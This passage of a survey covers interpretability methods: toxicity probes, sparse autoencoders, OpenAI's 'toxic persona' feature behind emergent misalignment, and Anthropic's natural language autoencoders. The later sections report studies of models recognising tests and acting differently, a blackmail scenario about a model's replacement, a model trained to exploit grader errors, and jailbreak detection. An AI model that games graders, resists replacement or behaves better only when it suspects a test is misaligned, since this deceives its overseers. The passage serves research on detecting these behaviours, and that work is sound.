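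Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity about as much as DPO in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO in the other two models. Yang and colleagues had selected these units, roughly half the network, because their contribution to toxicity fell during training, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. A second experiment gives better support because it used nothing from the trained models. They changed the strengths of 55 per cent of the units by 1 per cent each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but it also made the text somewhat worse, and they chose these settings after comparing several.

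The later study also found that DPO hardly altered the value vectors and worked through many small changes. But the toxicity did not turn out to be located in a few identifiable vectors. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached the same conclusion by removing the 500 most toxic vectors, which lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They point out that a vector with harmless associations can promote obscenities when its strength is negative, so the remaining vectors can together produce toxic output.

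### One direction or many

Duan and colleagues think that all the layers share a small set of toxic directions. To support this, they took a direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100, and added it to average activations at the first and last layers. The words most closely associated with the resulting activations were obscenities. But a large enough multiple would produce this result at any layer.

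Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained a separate toxicity probe at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the probe they examined closely had weights spread over many of the activation's numbers. They concluded that no single direction describes toxicity throughout the model.

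Even at one layer, the direction may not be unique. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained several probes on the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each on a different set of 500 examples, and the probes had low cosine similarity with one another. In a space with so many dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same two groups of texts. The weights $w$ are therefore one workable way to detect toxicity, but their exact values are weak evidence of how the model itself represents it.

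Toxicity remained readable after further training. Wehner and Fritz applied DPO to the same model, which cut the share of toxic replies from 23 to 11 per cent, and then trained new probes. These had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 77 per cent of the time. The AUC was higher when probes had selected the preferred replies for training, at 0.93 with one probe and 0.99 with ten. This is mildly reassuring given Karnofsky's worry that penalising bad internal states would teach systems to hide them. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once, the results were noisy, and a small model trained to be less toxic is a poor proxy for a capable model that might hide its internal states.

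Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found similar persistence with probes for harmful requests. He trained the probes on four models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models further trained as chatbots or reasoning models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the main test.

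In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) regard this persistence as a weakness of DPO, because toxic behaviour can return. They instead train the model until a classifier can no longer easily use its activations to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones.

### What the labels leave out

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the texts with one label from those with the other, which may not be what the researcher intended. Insults contain insulting words, so a probe can do well by tracking vocabulary. It will then fail to distinguish mentioning an insult from using one, as in the last row of the invented example.

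Programs that classify text directly have the same problem. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several on replies that experts had written to rebut hate speech. These replies often quote the offending phrase, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, wrongly flagged 20 per cent of them. Lee and colleagues used Perspective to measure the toxicity of GPT-2's output, so their scores may share some of the probe's errors.

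Tsatsos tried to separate harm from alarming words by training his probes on harmful and benign prompts that share the same vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" On held-out prompts from this set, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes evidently detected something beyond vocabulary, but they still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

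A probe may also respond to toxicity in the text a language model reads rather than in the text it writes. The GPT-2 probe learned from comments that people had written. A model that answers an insult politely still has to process the insult, so a probe trained this way could give a high score even when the model's reply won't be toxic. Wehner and Fritz reduced this problem by averaging activations only over the tokens the model generated.

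The labels also reflect the judgement of whoever supplied them. Wehner and Fritz took theirs from another classifier, counting a reply as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, so their probe learned to predict that classifier's labels. When Lee and colleagues broke their 128 toxic vectors down into a few main directions, one direction corresponded largely to words for women and women's bodies, which they attributed to the dataset and the model. A probe trained on such data could classify a harmless sentence about breastfeeding as toxic and still score well on held-out comments if the labellers had made the same association.

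Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as one concept. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) divides harmfulness into 55 subcategories and trains a probe for each, with high accuracy. The same activations can therefore yield one broad direction or 55 narrow ones, depending on the labels. Researchers also can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought to look for, which is one reason they have developed methods that find features without labels.

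## Finding concepts in a network without labels

Researchers can look for concepts that nobody has labelled by checking what each of a network's neurons, its individual units, responds to. This sometimes works. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

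Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions one in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, the researchers found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a researcher very little about the text.

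The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, with each neuron belonging to many combinations. The combinations interfere with one another, but usually only slightly, because any given text involves only a few of the features.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe an imaginary model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model has to predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron switches on in only one situation, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three words in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it switches on in two, the model always guesses between two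 words, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that mixes unrelated situations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a network that researchers train on another network's activations, and it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations, like the toxicity direction in the previous section, but nobody tells the autoencoder what the direction should mean. It works in three steps:

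1. It takes in an activation $x$ from one layer of the network.
2. For each entry $i$ in the dictionary, it computes a strength $f_i = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + b_i)$. Nearly all the strengths should come out as zero.
3. It rebuilds the activation from the entries that are left, $\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$ and $b$ is a constant.

The second step uses the same kind of weighted sum as a probe does, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels.

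The weights, directions and constants all come from training. The usual loss, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives it, is the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries or large strengths. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues give every direction length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

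Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, with the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0.6, 0.8) for cars and (0, 1) for boats. The first neuron responds to cats and cars, and the second to cars and boats. If the activation is (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as 5 times the car entry, or as 3 times the cat entry plus 4 times the boat entry. The strengths add up to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours using the car entry.

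A picture of a cat on a boat could produce the same activation, and then the answer would be wrong. The penalty acts like the prior in Bayes' rule. When more than one set of features could explain the activation, the penalty favors the set with fewer features, on the assumption that few are present at once.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Researchers usually call the entries features, but Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really composed of them or just conveniently described by them.

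### How a feature gets its name

A trained dictionary is only a numbered list of directions. To name an entry, researchers run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the entry most, and describe what they have in common. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), dictionaries now routinely have between 100,000 and 10 million entries, so a language model usually writes the descriptions.

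*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a typical test of such descriptions. One language model gets up to ten of the passages that activate a feature most, plus some that activate it less, and writes a one-sentence description of the feature. A second model gets only this description and a new passage, and predicts whether the feature is active there. Some of these test passages are deliberately hard because they activate a similar feature but not this one.

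In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, this feature is active when the bridge is mentioned in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, and when it is shown in pictures. Anthropic also reported that Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge when the researchers turned up the feature's strength.

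The name may still be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name comes only from the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and those could be about the bridge even if the feature is weakly active on many unrelated texts.

### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to investigate a side effect of training called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained the company's GPT-4o model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

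In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggests freelance work and selling valuables, while a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using the model as it was before its training as a chatbot. This autoencoder enforces sparsity by keeping only the 64 strongest entries for each token. They then searched for features that could explain the malicious answers:

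1. They ran 44 questions that tend to provoke such answers through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 features and added the direction of each, one at a time, to the original model's activations, to see whether this made its answers malicious.
3. For the 40 features with the largest effect, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest one that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
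4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and examined the texts that activated each of them.

Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten features #10 because it came tenth in the first ranking. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd. In conversations with chatbots, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an immoral character. Its peak activity distinguishes these immoral-character prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a type of character and named it the "toxic persona" feature.

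When they turned the feature up in the original GPT-4o, the model responded like a comically evil character. Offered a single wish, it answered "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Some of the responses were incoherent or stopped abruptly, and OpenAI calls this method a "blunt instrument". Turning the feature down in the misaligned models made them less malicious. It almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but was less effective on the one trained to give bad legal information.

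Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. They strengthened the feature in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the training texts. Its predictions improved for all the sets of incorrect advice and got worse for almost all the sets of correct advice. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training texts, and later training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with the character's other habits.

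No single feature fully explains the misalignment, since none of the misaligned models behaved quite like the original model with one feature turned up. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and they have different effects. Turning up #10 produces more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while turning up one of the sarcasm features does produce factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning these back up can undo the misalignment.

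In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Turning up a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for those most closely connected to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict.

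#### A possible early warning

Among the models trained on advice and code, the increase in #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. The feature's activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. But the feature was not very active in some models that gave malicious answers after training on text written by people. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause in those models, since many of the answers were barely coherent.

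The autoencoder learned its dictionary without labels, but the search for #10 relied on questions already known to provoke the behaviour and on another model to judge the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the texts they had trained the misaligned models on. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three of the sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone reading the list from the top would have reached these features fairly soon, but would still have had to recognise their importance.

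### Comparisons with ordinary probes

If the features match concepts the model uses, they should also help with practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training probes on autoencoder features instead of raw activations. They included difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, where they thought a few clean features might have an advantage. On average, the feature probes did worse than ordinary probes in every condition. They did better on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way to add them to ordinary methods that consistently improved the results.

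In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similarly disappointing result. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a Gemma model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They expected a probe with only a few features to be less easily misled by accidental patterns, so they tested their probes on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

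The team also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations $\hat x$. On new jailbreaks, it did significantly worse than a probe trained on the original activations $x$, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but still considered the autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

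These results are compatible with OpenAI's. In both comparisons, the researchers already had labels for what they wanted to detect, and an ordinary probe can make full use of them. The toxic persona feature was useful because nobody knew in advance which concept to look for. DeepMind's autoencoders were similarly useful for revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also uncover such problems.

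### Missing features and wrong names

A dictionary can also have gaps. *DECODE*, a 2026 paper on failures in the naming process, describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but does not activate in some arbitrary cases because another feature activates instead.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose that texts about animals add (1, 0) to the activation and that texts about dogs also add (0, 1), giving (1, 1). Rebuilding this from an animal entry and a dog entry takes strengths that add up to 2. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41, so the autoencoder may learn that entry for dogs instead. The animal feature then responds to cats and horses but misses every dog, even though each feature looks fine when tested separately.

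*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features but still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

A feature's name can also be wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in a small Qwen model whose strongest examples were statements like the speaker saying it is only an AI. The obvious name is "AI disclaimer", but turning the feature up made the disclaimers disappear. Without any change, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained one. At a medium setting, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those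 answers were fully coherent.

They then suppressed this feature and two others, which seemed to concern philosophy of mind and a sense of wonder. With any one of the three suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. With all three suppressed, some recipes turned into sentences with placeholders where the ingredients should be, an effect that could not be guessed from the features' names.

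An accurate description can also fail to identify the feature, because many features may fit it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore treats every description as a hypothesis that researchers have to test against alternatives.

#### Choosing better names

Better names for features can improve the results. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simple methods were better than autoencoder features at making a model write about a chosen topic. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected many of the features had the wrong names. They chose new names using posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which users tag with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on others, and kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to affect the model's output.

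They then turned up each feature while the model followed unrelated instructions. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic. The three ratings are combined as

$$\frac{3}{1/r_1+1/r_2+1/r_3},$$

which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentions baseball but ignores the instruction earns nothing. For several of the sites, the features did about as well as LoRA, a cheap form of further training. Simply asking the model to include the topic still worked better.

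This is evidence that bad names caused part of the earlier failure. But the new names came from labelled posts, so the method loses some of the advantage of working without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches and adjusted the strength for each feature separately, so their results come from a favourable selection of the dictionary's features.

### Features in brain scans

Like a single neuron, a single voxel can respond to several unrelated things. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset instead of network activations. Each dictionary entry is a pattern of voxel activity within one region of the visual cortex. As in Brain-IT, they supplemented the measured scans with predicted ones.

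To name a pattern, they collected the photographs that activated it most and used language models to suggest what these had in common. They compiled a list of about 1,300 concepts from the suggestions for the most consistent patterns, then used another model to check which concepts appeared in each photograph. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its top photographs that show the concept, multiplied by up to two if the concept is rare. They used half the photographs to choose the best concept for each pattern and the other half to calculate the final score.

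The table shows the share of concepts for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5 in the first participant. Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older method that splits a signal into statistically independent parts.

| Method | Measured scans only | With predicted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| ICA | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Sparse autoencoders and ICA | 6.1% | 21.5% |

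The autoencoders had a clear advantage over ICA only when data were scarce, but they found about 9,000 patterns that matched some concept, compared with 226 for ICA. Some patterns are quite specific. In a region known to respond to bodies, Wasserman and colleagues found patterns for surfing, tennis and brushing teeth.

Even the best combination covered little more than a fifth of the concepts. With the adjustment for rare concepts, a score above 0.5 can mean that only slightly more than a quarter of the photographs show the concept. The names are also uncertain. Tennis is one of the tight clusters that Shirakawa and colleagues found in this dataset, and its photographs also share features such as the courts and the players' poses. A pattern that responds to any of these features would also be named "tennis".

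*Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (Grosbard, Geva and Yovel, 2026) addresses this problem with MINE, a method that does not use a sparse autoencoder. MINE trains an encoding model to predict the responses of 83,071 voxels from the activations of a model that handles both pictures and text. For each voxel and photograph, it identifies the parts of the picture that contributed most to the prediction and translates the corresponding activations into words. A language model then summarises these words, first for each photograph and then for the voxel as a whole.

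In a region that responds to faces, one voxel's description includes hair, glasses and hats, and another's includes close-ups of animal faces. Grosbard and colleagues tested such descriptions by having an image generator add the described content to photographs that activated the voxel weakly, or remove it from photographs that activated the voxel strongly. The predicted response rose when the content was added and fell when it was removed. Adding the described content had more effect than adding randomly chosen content from the same strongly activating photographs.

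However, the responses to the edited pictures were predictions from the encoding model, not measurements from people in a scanner. On average, the model explains about 30 per cent of the variation in a voxel's real responses. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is causal for the model but only correlational for the brain, and that confirming the descriptions will take new experiments with people in a scanner.

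## Describing activations in plain language

A probe gives a score for one concept, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features that someone still has to name. A verbalizer is a language model that researchers train to describe the content of an activation in words. It can produce sentences about things nobody thought to look for, which is closer to what people usually mean by mind-reading. But a language model writes fluently whether or not the activation supports the text, much as an image generator fills in details that a brain scan doesn't specify.

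### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer questions. An oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model whose activations it reads. Its prompt contains a question, for example whether a text is positive, and a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, a program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

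$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector exactly as long as the one already there, whichever layer it came from.

Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions made from labelled datasets. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations, so the answers come from the text.

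They then tested the oracles on 20 versions of a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any retrained model.

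An oracle might succeed on many tasks by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained several models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations while the models read only "My name is" and a name. The oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time when asked for details such as the person's favourite food, while an untrained copy was right about 5 per cent of the time. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The open models themselves could answer more than 80 per cent of such questions. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was not in the text but missed most of it, possibly because a name alone does not bring all the facts into the activations.

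Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information, and they give no measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. If the possible answers are known in advance, they recommend having the oracle score each one, which turns the task back into identifying the answer from a list.

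### Natural Language Autoencoders

Questions with known answers cover only what researchers already know how to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a verbalizer without such questions. They paired it with a reconstructor, a second language model that receives only the verbalizer's text and must rebuild the activation from it. This setup resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the list of feature strengths.

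The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final linear step turns the reconstructor's activation into an estimate of the original.

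Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $z$ a description of the activation $h$. Training minimises the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\Big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

with every activation scaled to length 1. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error from guessing the average activation every time. The share of $\mathcal{L}_0$ that the autoencoder eliminates is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

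$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}.$$

If $\mathcal{L}_0$ were 0.8 and the autoencoder's error were 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

This loss does not require the description to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they added a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

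The instructions for these summaries told Claude to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. The verbalizer therefore learned to write as if reporting a model's thoughts before it had any feedback on reconstruction, so the style alone is no evidence that such thoughts exist.

The two parts then train together. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a description, and the reconstructor's estimate determines the reward:

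$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. If three descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text in ordinary English. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

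### From a rabbit to a mouse

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description referred repeatedly to a rabbit. This suggested the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

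$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{mouse}})-R(z_{\text{rabbit}}).$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5 but not in Opus 4.6.

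The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, as adding the toxicity direction does with swear words. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the resulting difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector of this kind, although the edit mentioned no particular number.

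Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw a weaker conclusion in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

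### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In all five such conversations they examined, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

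This made the researchers suspect the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, the model would have learned to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. The descriptions had led them to a cause they could check outside the network, which makes this some of the best evidence for the method.

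#### Signs that the model suspected a test

Anthropic also uses descriptions of activations to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, but this use has no such outside check. The tests are invented scenarios, and a model that recognises one as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one scenario, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

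To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of each response. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test, and one positive was enough to flag the response. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of responses were flagged in a test of destructive actions while coding, though the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations with users.

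Because nobody can observe whether the model really took a scenario for a test, the researchers made three changes that ought to affect such a belief and checked whether the measure followed:

1. They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.
2. They added or subtracted a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not. Adding it raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
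3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though some of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would pass all three checks. In one published example that supports their objection, the judge counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign that the model knew it was being tested, but a model can recognise the format of a problem without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. The second check has another weakness, because if researchers add the concept of a test to the activations, a working verbalizer should mention tests whether or not the model believes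 it is in one.

The percentages also depend on the rule for flagging. If one description in 200 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, checking 50 descriptions would flag 22 per cent of responses. The low rate in real conversations shows that errors are much rarer there, but they may be more common on text that resembles a test. In the blackmail scenario, the method missed cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

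#### Finding a hidden motive

Researchers also tried the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers. The model had learned about these errors from a fictional research paper, and its habits included putting chocolate in recipes. An automated investigator that could read descriptions of the model's activations, but not its training data, found the motive behind these habits in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without the descriptions.

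The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained the fictional paper. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This matters less to an investigator who only wants to find the motive than to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

Anthropic has continued to use the method. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), the method revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

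### Confabulation

The description of the rabbit poem also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Descriptions often contain such inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into separate claims and check those about the input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false ones were still related to the text. In one example, the description wrongly claimed that a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

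Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes and repeated points in the descriptions, and try to confirm anything important by another method.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model answered questions about the original text using only the autoencoder's description, and also tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

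| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description taken up by them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can thus be very useful for answering questions even when the text doesn't support most of its claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader could still work out that the text was revealing someone's real name.

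(The table probably overstates confabulation in the strict sense. A claim about what the model expects to come next can be true of the activation and have no support in the text so far.)

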